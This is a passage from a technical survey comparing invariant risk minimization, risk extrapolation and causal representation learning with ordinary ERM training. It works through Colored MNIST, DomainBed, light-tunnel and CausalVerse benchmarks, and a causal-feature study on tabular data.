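3. Color the digit green for label 0 and red for label 1, but swap the colors in some cases: 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

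Color agrees with the label 80% or 90% of the time in training, but only 10% in the test. The table gives the results and the accuracy of a rule that uses only color.

| Predictor | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape | 75% | 75% |
| Color alone | 85% | 10% |

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) relies mostly on color and does much worse than chance on the test set. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) closes about nine-tenths of the gap between ERM and the grayscale model, which receives no color information, without color being specified in advance as the feature to ignore.

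The design favors invariance, though. The flipped labels limit shape to 75% accuracy, so color is the better predictor in training, and any method that only minimizes training error will use it. The penalty can detect reliance on color because color's reliability differs between the two training environments. The correlation between color and label reverses in the test environment. If color had disagreed with the label 15% of the time in that environment, the color rule would have scored 85%, ten points more than any rule based on shape. Ignoring color improves test accuracy only if the disagreement exceeds 25%.

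Success on Colored MNIST also does not show that IRM's form of invariance is the right one. Arjovsky and colleagues note that conditional domain adaptation, which makes the distribution of features within each class the same across environments, could in principle do equally well. This is possible because the mix of digits is the same in every environment, and the technique would fail if the mix changed.

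### Labels that people assign

Arjovsky and colleagues concede that ERM should do well on many ordinary image problems, where annotators label what they see in a picture. If the picture nearly determines the label and annotators everywhere follow the same rule, then P(Y|X) is the same in every environment. A single predictor is then best for all of them, and ERM will find it given enough varied data and a flexible enough model. They expect IRM to help more when the label comes from something other than the image, as when a biopsy provides the label for an X-ray. Colored MNIST resembles the biopsy case because its labels are randomly flipped, so the digit's shape does not fully determine the label and color carries extra information about it.

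The concession that ERM can succeed on data labeled by people covers most of the standard image datasets. But ERM can still fail on such data if it comes from too few environments. The camera-trap network of Beery and colleagues lost 22 points of accuracy at new locations, although an animal's species does not depend on where the camera is. Its ten training locations were evidently too few.

IRM may not help in these cases either. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a two-feature example. Let a be a shape feature that always equals the label, 0 or 1, and b a background feature that is also 0 or 1 and usually equals a. Suppose a rule predicts 1 when a + 0.5b exceeds 0.75. The rule makes no mistakes in any training environment, so no classifier can beat it and it satisfies the IRM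 constraint. But if a new environment has backgrounds with b = 2, the rule predicts 1 for them even when a is 0. Adding training environments would not expose this error if b were still always 0 or 1.

One remedy, called an information bottleneck, chooses the accurate invariant predictor that carries the least information about the input. A predictor that uses only feature a carries less information than one that uses both features. In practice, the method adds a third term to IRMv1, a constant times the variance of the predictor's output, because variance is easier to minimize than information.

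On a larger simulated problem of this type with three environments, ERM was wrong 42% of the time and IRM 45%, and adding the variance term brought both to zero. With six environments, ERM with the variance term was wrong 2% of the time, but IRM with the same term was wrong 43% of the time. So when the invariant features determine the label, most of the improvement comes from the variance term, and the invariance penalty can increase the error. The penalty is more useful when those features leave some of the label unexplained. In one such simulated regression, the squared error was 13.4 for ERM, 11.2 for IRM and 11.7 for IRM with the variance term, compared with 10.4 for a model trained with the spurious correlations removed. Ahuja and colleagues recommend combining IRM with the variance term for users who do not know which situation they are in.

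### Comparing errors instead of classifiers

A simpler way to look for invariance is to compare how well a predictor does in each environment. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, propose a method (REx) that penalizes differences in risk. Its main version, V-REx, minimizes

Σ_e R_e + β · (variance of the R_e across environments)

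On Colored MNIST, predicting the label from color is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 10% in the other, while the best rule based on shape is wrong 25% of the time in both. If β, the weight on V-REx's penalty for differences in risk between environments, is large enough, the shape rule has a lower V-REx loss than the color rule, even though its error is higher in both environments.

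The word "extrapolation" comes from another version, which minimizes the largest weighted sum of the training risks, where the weights add up to 1 but some can be negative. With weights of 8 and −7, the color rule's error is 8 × 20% − 7 × 10% = 90%, the same as its error in the test environment. The shape rule's error is still 25%. If the weights cannot be negative, the color rule's error never exceeds 20%, which is lower than the shape rule's, so guarding against the worst training environment still favors color. A network trained to minimize its largest training risk scored 22.3% in the test, against 68.7% for V-REx and 66.9% for IRM. Some of these results came from tuning on the test set, which a real user could not do.

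REx and IRM fail in different situations. In the worked example with s = 10 and s = 20, the predictor that uses X1 alone has errors of 10 and 20 because the label is noisier in the second environment. The ERM predictor, which relies on the symptom, has errors of 0.92 and 0.96. These errors are lower and closer together, so the ERM predictor has a lower V-REx objective for any β. Krueger and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations with varying noise, where IRM did better.

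REx has the advantage when the inputs also change. Under covariate shift alone, IRM's constraint removes nothing, because a predictor that uses all the features is already invariant. V-REx still pushes the model to improve where its error is highest. Krueger and colleagues made three versions of Colored MNIST in which the mix of classes, digits or shades also differed between the training environments, and V-REx beat IRM on all of them. When they tried 340 random hyperparameter settings at some of the largest imbalances, IRM never beat chance. V-REx beat chance with only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of the settings on the three versions, so it was also hard to tune. On more realistic image benchmarks, both methods performed about as well as ERM.

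### Nonlinear classifiers

IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling a prediction would improve it. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) allows more flexible classifiers by treating training as a game with one player per environment. Each player controls a classifier, and the model's prediction is the average of theirs. The players take turns adjusting their classifiers to reduce the error in their own environments. The game is in equilibrium when no player can reduce its error further by changing its own classifier.

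At equilibrium, the average classifier must be optimal in every environment. Each player can move the average to any classifier by changing its own, so if it has no reason to change, the average is already the best available for its environment. The equilibria are therefore exactly the invariant predictors, and the proof also covers many nonlinear classifiers. However, Lu and colleagues point out that this shows invariance only in the training environments.

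On Colored MNIST, one version of the game scored 59.9% in the test, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points over ten runs, while IRM scored 62.8%, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points. On a similar dataset of clothing images, another version scored 70.2%, against 55.3% for IRM. But the game did not stabilize during training. On the clothing images, training accuracy swung between about 88%, when the model relied on color, and 75%, when it largely ignored color. Ahuja and colleagues stopped training once accuracy fell below a threshold they chose by looking at the accuracy plot. This works if one already knows that the less accurate state is better.

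A more recent method has stronger theory but a narrower use. *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) trains a predictor alongside a separate network for each environment. Each of these networks searches for patterns in the predictor's errors, using only the variables that the predictor uses. If it finds any, some other function of those variables would predict better in that environment, so training penalizes the predictor. This catches nonlinear discrepancies that IRMv1 can miss. Gu and colleagues prove that the method can recover the invariant variables and their nonlinear relation to the label from as few as two environments, if those environments differ enough to expose every misleading variable. But the method only selects among given variables, so the guarantee does not apply to features that a network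 has to construct from pixels.

### How strong should the penalty be?

All of these methods need a penalty strength, and the best value is hard to know in advance. In *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, Wang, He and Cui (2026) analyze the effect of increasing the penalty in small models where they can measure reliance on each feature. V-REx gradually reduces reliance on an unstable feature but never quite eliminates it. IRM also reduces reliance gradually at first, but at high penalty strengths reliance can rise again or drop suddenly.

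The penalty can also damage features the model should keep. With 256 examples per environment, it began to damage stable features at lower strengths than with 8,192, because chance differences between small samples look like real instability. Accuracy in new environments improved only when the penalty suppressed the unstable feature and left the stable ones intact. These experiments used simple, artificial data, but the problem is likely to be worse in practice, where nobody can directly measure which features a network relies on.

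*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, from 2025, proposes a penalty for linear models that varies by feature. It minimizes

pooled squared error + γ · Σ_j v_j |β_j|

where β_j is the weight on feature j, and v_j is a bound on how much predictions can vary between environments when the model includes that feature. Features with a stable relation to the label cost little, and unstable ones cost more. At γ = 0 the result is ordinary least squares, and as γ increases it moves continuously towards the causal predictor. A user can stop partway, as with anchor regression.

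The method avoids an exhaustive search if it needs to check only small groups of variables together. Some form of this assumption is unavoidable, given the NP-hardness result. The method also needs a list of meaningful variables, so another method would have to extract them from the pixels before it could be used on photographs.

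## The case for causal representation learning

Causal representation learning aims to extract meaningful variables from raw data such as pixels. IRM looks for features that help to predict one label, but this more ambitious program tries to recover all the causal variables behind the data, together with the graph that connects them. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, describe an observation X, such as a photograph, as

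X = g(V_1, …, V_n)

The V's are latent variables, meaning the data do not record them directly. The mixing function g, usually nonlinear, maps them to an observation. For a photograph of a cow, the latent variables might include the animal's species, its pose, the ground cover and the height of the sun. The learner receives only the pixels and must infer both the variables and the equations that link them.

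If causal representation learning worked, the methods for choosing among known variables would apply to photographs too. A learner could run invariant causal prediction on the recovered variables, or keep the stable symptoms and drop the others. It could also reuse the same variables for many tasks, whereas IRM learns a new representation for each label.

### Independent mechanisms and sparse shifts

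Causal representation learning starts from the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that the process generating the data consists of modules, one per variable, that "do not inform or influence each other". The claim that mechanisms do not influence each other is Haavelmo's autonomy again. The principle also claims that knowing one mechanism gives us no information about another.

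Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Altitude affects temperature similarly in both countries, but the stations are at different altitudes. To use invented numbers, suppose temperature falls by 6°C per kilometer, other influences add noise with a standard deviation of 3°C, and the standard deviation of altitude is 500 meters in Austria and 1,000 meters in Switzerland. A regression that predicts temperature from altitude then has the same slope in both countries, but one that predicts altitude from temperature adds 83 meters for each degree colder in Austria and 133 meters in Switzerland.

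Schölkopf and colleagues derive from this principle the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms. If so, a causal model should adapt quickly. Suppose we sort altitude and temperature into ten bands each. Specifying the distribution of altitude takes 9 numbers, and specifying the distribution of temperature within every altitude band takes 90 in total. If only the distribution of altitude differs in a new country, the causal model has to re-estimate only the 9. A model that starts with the distribution of temperature and then predicts altitude from it has to re-estimate all 99, so it needs more data. *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (2019) proposes using this difference as a training signal, so that training favors whichever way of organizing the model's knowledge adapts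 fastest.

The saving depends on which mechanism changes. If the effect of altitude on temperature changes instead, the causal model must re-estimate 90 of its 99 numbers, and its advantage nearly disappears. *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* also acknowledges that it is hard to check directly how many mechanisms have changed. Butler and colleagues argued that in medicine several components of the distribution usually change at once. This can still be consistent with the hypothesis, because one new piece of hospital equipment can alter both the distribution of the inputs and their relation to the label.

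Changes are sparse only when we describe them with the right variables. If a finger moves and makes a cube fall, the positions of the finger and the cube change, but so do many pixels. A change in lighting can alter every pixel. A learner can therefore look for variables that confine the differences between environments to a few mechanisms.

### Why observation is not enough

Unfortunately, even an unlimited supply of pictures does not generally reveal the right variables. Take pictures of a ball whose size and brightness vary independently. The following steps produce a second pair of variables that explains the pictures equally well:

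1. Rescale size and brightness so that each has a standard normal distribution. This is possible for any continuous variable and loses no information.
2. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees, so that one new variable is proportional to the sum of the old ones and the other to their difference. Independent standard normal variables are still independent and standard normal after a rotation.
3. Undo the rescaling. The new variables now have the same distribution as the original size and brightness, but each of them depends on both.
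4. Define a new mixing function that converts the new variables back into size and brightness and then draws the picture.

Both models produce the same pictures equally often, so no amount of data can favor one over the other. Yet a representation with one component for size and one for brightness is right under the first model and completely mixed up under the second. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that such an alternative exists for any set of two or more independent continuous factors. (A representation is disentangled if each component tracks a single factor.)

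A method might still succeed on particular data if its built-in assumptions fit that data. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. Random starting weights and settings seemed to affect disentanglement more than the choice of method. They also found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without knowing the true factors.

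Causal relations between the latent variables add another ambiguity. Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, give a small numerical example. Let C be a cause and E its effect, with

E := −C + N

where C and N are independent and have variance 1. Two sensors record X1 = −2E + 2C and X2 = 2E − C. Someone who sees only the readings could equally well suppose that C and N are the latent variables, with no causal link between them, and that X1 = −2N + 4C and X2 = 2N − 3C. Substituting N = E + C shows that the readings are identical. The effect of C on E has become part of the mixing function.

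Cutting the variance of C to a quarter doesn't help distinguish the two accounts, because both predict the same new readings. Setting E independently of C would be more informative. The readings would then change in a way that no intervention on just one of two unlinked variables could produce, which would reveal the arrow from C to E. But preliminary calculations by Squires and colleagues suggest that this experiment alone would not determine the coefficients.

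### What restores identifiability

One solution is therefore to intervene on every latent variable. The theorems usually require perfect interventions, which cut a variable off from its parents but may leave it random. With soft interventions, part of the graph may remain ambiguous.

Several environments can also be enough to recover the latent variables without controlled experiments, if their distribution changes sufficiently between environments. One such method, Sufficient Change, needs at least 2n + 1 environments to recover n changing variables.

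Time is another source of information, since causes come before their effects. The CITRIS method learns from sequences of images and assumes that variables affect each other only from one step to the next. It also needs a record of which variable someone intervened on at each step.

Finally, a learner can use paired views, which are simultaneous recordings that share some of their causes. If a camera and a light meter both respond to the color of a lamp, the information common to both recordings is about the lamp. Extracting this common information generally recovers the shared variables only as a block, without separating them.

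### A theorem for nonlinear mixing

Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, prove a result that assumes no particular formula for the mechanisms or the mixing function. Its conditions are as follows:

1. There are n latent variables, and the learner knows n. They follow a structural causal model with no cycles and with independent noise terms, and they have no conditional independences except those that the graph implies.
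2. The observation is a smooth, invertible function of the latent variables, with no added noise. This function and the mechanisms without interventions are the same in every environment.
3. For each latent variable, the data include at least one pair of environments with different perfect interventions on that variable alone. The learner knows which environments form a pair but not which variable each pair concerns.
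4. All the probability densities are smooth and positive everywhere. For each pair, the ratio of the intervened variable's two densities always rises or always falls as the variable increases.

The theorem states that if an encoder and graph meet the same conditions and reproduce the distribution of the data in every environment, they recover every latent variable and every arrow, up to two ambiguities. The variables may come in a different order, and each may be a smooth, invertible function of the true one.

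Pairs help because the two environments that intervene on V_1 share the other mechanisms and the mixing function. These cancel when we divide a picture's probability density in one environment by its density in the other, leaving a ratio that depends only on V_1. For example, if the first intervention draws V_1 from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the second from one with mean 1 and variance 1, the logarithm of the ratio is ½ − V_1. With enough data, a classifier trained to tell the two environments apart would therefore have to learn V_1.

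The ambiguities do little harm if the aim is to predict a label, since a flexible predictor can undo a change of scale. They matter more for other uses. A learned variable for brightness might run from bright to dark or from dark to bright, and nothing identifies it as brightness. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that we therefore cannot predict the exact outcome of an intervention, although an information-theoretic measure of the strength of each causal influence is the same on any scale.

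Under these conditions, ten latent variables require at least twenty environments, each with a clean intervention on one variable. Moving a camera trap to a new location is not such an intervention, because it changes the background, lighting and viewing angle at once. The experiments in the paper's main text use only simulated data with two latent variables. In these experiments, the model with the correct graph and intervention targets usually fitted best and approximately recovered the latent variables.

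Squires and colleagues prove that if both the causal model and the mixing are linear, one perfect intervention per latent variable, together with data from an environment with no intervention, is enough to identify the latent causal model. They also show that fewer interventions can fail. With soft interventions, their method recovers which latent variables cause which, but not whether each cause is direct or indirect. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) extends the linear result to cases with more latent variables than observed ones, if the noise is not normally distributed.

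Squires and colleagues suggest applying their method to cell biology, where the latent variables would be a cell's internal state and the interventions would be exposures to different molecules. They admit that not every molecule will disrupt just one mechanism. They fitted their model to data on 90,000 lung cancer cells with various mutations, then simulated new data from the fitted model. Their method recovered the model from the simulated data, but it used between one million and 100 million samples, far more than the 90,000 real cells.

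### When the variables are already known

Causal discovery is an easier problem because the data already record the causal variables and only the graph is unknown. Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle*, prove that three environments can be enough to identify the graph, however many variables there are. The mechanisms must be the same in all three, while the noise distributions differ. Montagna and Locatello have in mind natural experiments, such as New Jersey raising its minimum wage when neighboring Pennsylvania did not.

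The method also computes a ratio for each variable. It measures how fast the logarithm of the probability density changes as the variable increases, subtracts the result in each auxiliary environment from the result in the base environment, and divides one difference by the other. If the variable does not affect any other variable, its mechanism cancels out of the ratio, which then depends only on the variable's own noise and is independent of all the other variables. A statistical test can detect this independence. The method then removes the variable and repeats these steps until all the variables are in causal order.

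The theorem assumes that there are no hidden common causes or cycles, that one can calculate the noise terms from the observed variables, and that every noise distribution changes. In simulations with 3,000 observations per environment, the estimated order conflicted with about 10% of the true arrows for three variables and 30% for twenty. The other methods compared, which did not use the environments, did no better than guessing. Montagna and Locatello present their algorithm mainly as a check on the theory.

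They also argue that knowing the graph allows reliable predictions under interventions, but their experiments measure only the causal order. The result also does not solve the problem of photographs, because it requires each observed variable to have its own causal equation, and one pixel does not normally cause another.

### A test with real images

Most tests of causal representation learning use data that researchers simulated to satisfy their own assumptions. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) instead uses a real device, a tunnel with a colored lamp at one end, a camera at the other, and two rotating polarizing filters between them. The five latent variables are the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. The computer running the experiment sets all five, so their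 true values are known.

The optics are simple, and an ordinary supervised network could recover all five variables from new images, so the images contain the necessary information. Some of it is subtle, however. An image's brightness depends on the difference between the two angles, and only a halo of reflections around the edge reveals each angle separately.

Gamella and colleagues tested one method from each of three families. They generated the latent variables to fit each method's assumptions and repeated the tests with noiseless simulated images.

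The first method, Contrastive CRL, uses interventions. It received 10,000 images from an environment without interventions and 10,000 from each of five environments with an intervention on one variable. The main score was the average correlation between each true variable and its counterpart in the learned representation, where 1 is perfect. The method scored 0.89 on the simulated images but only 0.29 on the real ones. Its estimated graphs averaged 2 errors with simulated images and 7.6 with real ones, and the graphs for the real images differed greatly between runs. This is probably because the method assumes mixing without noise, while a real lamp flickers and a real camera adds noise.

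The second method uses paired views. It recovered the lamp's color as a block from the camera and a set of light sensors. It failed to recover the filter angles from the camera and the angle sensors, even though those sensors measure the angles almost exactly. The network learned the angles from the sensor readings but not from the images. Performance was similar on simulated images, so camera noise can't be the main problem.

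CITRIS, which learns from sequences, also failed on both kinds of images. Its learned variables explained only 9% of the variation in their intended targets on real images and 12% on simulated ones.

The test was limited to one method per family, and the selection favored methods with public code. For CITRIS, Gamella and colleagues also left out the original procedure's model-selection step, which uses the true variables, because a real user would not have them. Different network designs or more data might have helped the second and third methods. Because the computer set the latent variables, the experiment tests assumptions about how causes produce images, but not about how real causes affect one another.

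Causal discovery has worked better in the same kind of tunnel. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) reports finding the causes of one light sensor's reading among 11 recorded variables. *CDFM* (2026), which describes a model trained entirely on simulated causal systems, reports strong results in inferring the causal graph from the tunnel's measurements. These results suggest that the hardest step is getting from the images to the variables.

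### CausalVerse

*CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test that uses realistic simulations. It contains about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos in 24 scenes, which include physical experiments, robots, traffic and people indoors. The number of latent variables ranges from three to more than a hundred. Because every scene is simulated, the true variables and causal graph are available.

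The table gives average results for three scenes with still images: a ball on a slope, a cylinder pressing on a spring, and the refraction of light. The first score is again the average correlation with the true variables. The second, R², is the share of the variation in a block of true variables that the learned variables can predict.

| Method | Average correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training on the true variables | 0.99 | 0.99 |
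| Sufficient Change | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism Sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Three of the four causal methods have a high R² but a much lower correlation. Their representations contain most of the information about the latent variables but do not separate it into the right components. This is a serious problem for prediction under shift, because if every component contains some information about the ground cover, dropping one of them does not remove that information from the predictor's input.

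The comparison is harsh because the scenes do not satisfy the methods' assumptions. Sufficient Change had only four environments, which is enough for one changing variable by its own formula. The multiview and contrastive methods are guaranteed to recover only blocks of variables, so they perform roughly as expected. When Chen and colleagues made a new version of the spring scene with enough environments for Sufficient Change, the method's average correlation clearly improved.

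Incorrect information about the environments was much more harmful. When Chen and colleagues gave Sufficient Change the wrong scene labels for pictures of people indoors, its R² fell to −6.8, far worse than always guessing the average. On two video scenes, the best of five methods designed for sequences had an average correlation of only about 0.25. CausalVerse also lacks the sensor noise that may have caused Contrastive CRL to fail in the light tunnel.

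### Recovery and prediction

None of these experiments shows that a method recovered the latent variables and, as a result, predicted better than ERM in a new environment. Chen and colleagues explain that evidence of both is scarce because researchers can check recovery in simulations, where they know the true variables, but usually test prediction on real datasets that don't record them. A gain in accuracy on those datasets might therefore come from causal features or from other useful correlations.

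The light tunnel could test both at once, since its true variables are known and researchers can change them at will. Kostin and colleagues have used it to study prediction under interventions, but their models took either sensor readings or CLIP image features as input, not latent variables recovered by a causal method.

In an older study of 12,000 models, Locatello and colleagues found no sign that better-disentangled representations reduced the number of labeled examples needed for later tasks. The study did not test distribution shift, and its methods ignored causal relations, so it doesn't refute the claim that a causal model would adapt faster.

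The clearest claim of better prediction comes from a method with a more modest goal. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, do not try to recover every latent variable or the full graph. Their method, SaCRL, learns features for predicting one label and chooses among three possible causal structures, each of which calls for a different kind of invariance:

| Structure | What must be the same in every environment |
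|---|---|
| The label causes the observed features | The distribution of the learned features within each class |
| Features cause the label, and a hidden variable affects the features | The distribution of the label given the learned features |
| A hidden variable affects both the label and some of its effects | The overall distribution of the learned features |

Imposing the wrong condition can remove useful information. For example, if a disease becomes more common, the overall distribution of its symptoms should change, and a method that forces this distribution to stay the same would have to discard the symptoms. SaCRL measures how badly its features violate each condition and gradually puts more weight on the one it can satisfy while still predicting well. The objective has to include prediction error because a constant feature would satisfy the first and third conditions perfectly.

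Behnam and Wang prove that, with sufficiently diverse environments and enough data, the method identifies the right one of the three structures. They report that it did so on simulated data and outperformed methods with a fixed type of invariance on Colored MNIST. But as with IRM, success on the standard version of Colored MNIST is weak evidence that the method chose the right kind of invariance, since the digit's shape satisfies all three conditions.

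They also report state-of-the-art accuracy on three image datasets from DomainBed, the benchmark collection that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz assembled for their comparison with ERM. These datasets do not record the true causal variables either, so nobody can check whether the method's features correspond to them.

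## The case for ordinary training on all features

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had co-written "Invariant Risk Minimization" (2019), built DomainBed in 2020 to test whether methods designed for new environments beat ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimization (ERM). They found that no method clearly did. Skeptics of causal methods still start from this result, and later studies have extended it to other kinds of data. These skeptics advise giving the model every available feature, tuning it carefully and accepting that some of what it learns will not be causal.

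### DomainBed

Earlier papers were hard to compare because they used different networks, data splits and tuning procedures. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran nine algorithms under identical conditions on seven image datasets, each divided into three to six environments. They hid each environment in turn, trained on the rest, and measured accuracy on the hidden one. For each algorithm, they drew 20 random sets of hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust, such as the penalty weight in invariant risk minimization (IRM). They ran the whole study three times with fresh random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

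The table gives average accuracy in the hidden environments, with hyperparameters chosen on held-back training data.

| Dataset | What differs between environments | ERM | IRM | Best of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Link between color and label | 52.0% | 51.8% | 52.0% |
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digit | 98.0% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| VLCS | Source of the photographs | 77.4% | 78.1% | 78.7% |
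| PACS | Photos, art, cartoons, sketches | 85.7% | 84.4% | 86.0% |
| Office-Home | Style of picture | 67.5% | 66.6% | 69.0% |
| Terra Incognita | Camera-trap location | 47.2% | 47.9% | 49.3% |
| DomainNet | Six styles of picture | 41.2% | 35.7% | 41.8% |

The last column makes the specialized methods look better than any one of them is, because a different method wins on almost every dataset. The best single algorithm, CORAL, matches the mean and covariance of the features across environments. It averaged 67.2% over the seven datasets, compared with 67.0% for ERM. IRM averaged 66.0%, and most of its gap with ERM comes from DomainNet. On the other six datasets, it trailed ERM by only about 0.2 points on average.

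ERM also beat the best published result on all four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them, including PACS, where the previous record was 84.5%. They attribute this to a larger network, stronger data augmentation (randomly cropping, flipping and recoloring the training images), careful tuning and, on Rotated MNIST, more training data. These changes might have improved the older methods too, so the result does not refute the papers that introduced them. But when every algorithm in the study had the same advantages, none beat ERM's average by more than one point.

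### Choosing a model without target data

An engineer who has trained 20 networks ordinarily picks the one that does best on held-out data from the distribution on which the model will be used, but in domain generalization there are no such data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore argue that choosing hyperparameters is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model. Ranking the 20 networks requires an assumption about how the new environment relates to the training environments. They conclude that an algorithm without a rule for choosing its hyperparameters is incomplete.

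They compared three rules:

1. **Training-domain validation** holds back some data from each training environment and picks the network with the highest accuracy on them. It assumes that the new environment resembles the training environments.
2. **Leave-one-domain-out** hides each training environment in turn, trains on the others, and picks the hyperparameters with the best average accuracy on the hidden ones. It assumes that all the environments, including the new one, are draws from the same population of environments.
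3. **Test-domain validation**, also called the oracle, picks the network that does best on labeled data from the test environment. A real user would not have these data.

On Colored MNIST, the choice of rule matters far more than the choice between ERM and IRM. The averages below cover all three environments, and the last two columns cover only the environment where the link between color and label reverses.

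| Selection rule | ERM, average | IRM, average | ERM, reversed | IRM, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 52.0% | 51.8% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Test-domain validation | 58.5% | 70.2% | 30.0% | 65.2% |

A model that used only color would score 10% in the reversed environment. Color predicts the label better than shape does on held-out training images, so training-domain validation selects networks that use color. IRM's search also produced networks that largely ignored color, as the oracle's 65.2% shows, but training-domain validation did not select them.

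Leaving out one environment doesn't help here either, because color predicts well in both training environments. Leaving one out does harm when the reversed environment is one of the two used for training. A network trained on either one learns to use color and then fails on the other, so the hyperparameters that score best are probably ones with which the network learns very little. In these cases IRM's accuracy is about 49%, no better than guessing.

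IRM can therefore solve Colored MNIST, but in this study it did so only when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose its hyperparameters using labels from the test environment. They do not consider this a valid way to compare methods, since anyone with such labels could train on them. With hyperparameters chosen this way, IRM averages 69.2% over all seven datasets and ERM 68.9%, but ERM leads by 1.8 points when Colored MNIST is excluded.

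A few labels from the new environment can make the choice much easier. Kostin and colleagues study linear regression with a set of candidate predictors, one for each set of features that might be invariant. They prove that if training data are plentiful and the inputs do not shift too much, n labeled target examples can be enough to exploit the best candidate when its error is lower than the others' by on the order of 1/n. Simple cross-validation may need a difference on the order of 1/√n. With 100 labels, these differences are 0.01 and 0.1, ignoring constants. If the difference is much smaller than 1/n, no algorithm can reliably benefit from knowing the candidates.

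Choosing a model without target data remains a research problem. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) describes 540 training runs on three DomainBed datasets with five algorithms, including ERM, IRM and V-REx, which penalizes differences in error between environments. It compares ways of choosing among the 51 versions of the network saved in each run, using only data from the training environments.

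### Newer comparisons

The 2020 figures are old, but ERM has improved since then along with its rivals. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a 2025 result in which ERM++, a version of ERM with additional tuning, outperformed all recent methods on DomainBed. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) is less favorable to ERM. On PACS, it reports 83.8% for ERM and 81.1% for IRM, but 85.5% for Fishr and 86.4% for SAGM, two newer methods that constrain the gradients used in training. ERM scored 85.7% on the same dataset in DomainBed's original study, so the two ERM baselines differ by 1.9 points, which is most of SAGM's 2.6-point lead.

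Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, ran a similar test on models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks on 95 tasks, comparing ERM with eight specialized methods, and concluded that the specialized methods offer only marginal improvements. This fits their results on sentiment analysis, where the best method scored 66.6% and ERM 65.6%, but not those on diagnosing motor faults from vibration and sound, where the best method scored 78.2% and ERM 69.9%. None of the eight methods was IRM or V-REx, so the study provides evidence about specialized training in general but little about causal methods.

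### Tables with named features

Comparisons on images test algorithms rather than sets of features. But the columns in a table of personal records are named, so researchers can pick out the likely causes and train a model on only those. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) did this for 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics.

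Fourteen of the tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark of distribution shifts in tabular data that Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt published in 2023. Each task sets aside one or more groups for testing. Models that predict income, for example, are trained on other regions of the United States and tested on New England. Models that predict unemployment are tested on people without a high school diploma, and models that predict hospital deaths are tested on patients insured by Medicare. Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt had already found that, as with images, no specialized algorithm consistently beat ERM.

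Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by consulting published research, government sources and a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the label and the label is unlikely to affect it. Their broader "arguably causal" set adds features that plausibly affect the label, even if the label may also affect them. They called a feature anti-causal if the label almost certainly affects it and it is hard to argue that the feature affects the label.

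For the diabetes task, which has 25 features and splits people by race, the sorting went as follows:

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | Sex, education, former smoking, marital status |
| Arguably causal (includes the four above) | 17 | Obesity, diet, exercise, alcohol, current smoking |
| Anti-causal | 6 | High blood pressure, heart disease, stroke, health insurance |

Obesity is only arguably causal because insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. Health insurance is anti-causal because the cost of treating diabetes encourages people to get insured.

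For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained a range of standard, robust and causal algorithms with 50 hyperparameter settings each, and selected models by their accuracy on held-back training data. They trained about 42,000 models for the main results. Using all the features gave the best accuracy in all 16 tasks, both in the training domains and in the new ones, up to statistical error. The arguably causal set came next, and the strictly causal set came last.

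The strictly causal models did so badly that in 7 of the 16 tasks they essentially predicted the most common label for everyone. This isn't surprising given their features. To predict income, they used age, sex, race and place of birth, but not education, occupation or hours worked. To predict deaths in intensive care, they used 5 of 7,491 features, and none of the 5 was a vital sign. The worst-case theorem for causal predictors requires all the direct causes, so testing such incomplete sets tells us little about it. The arguably causal sets are a fairer test because they probably include most of the recorded causes, and they didn't beat the full set either.

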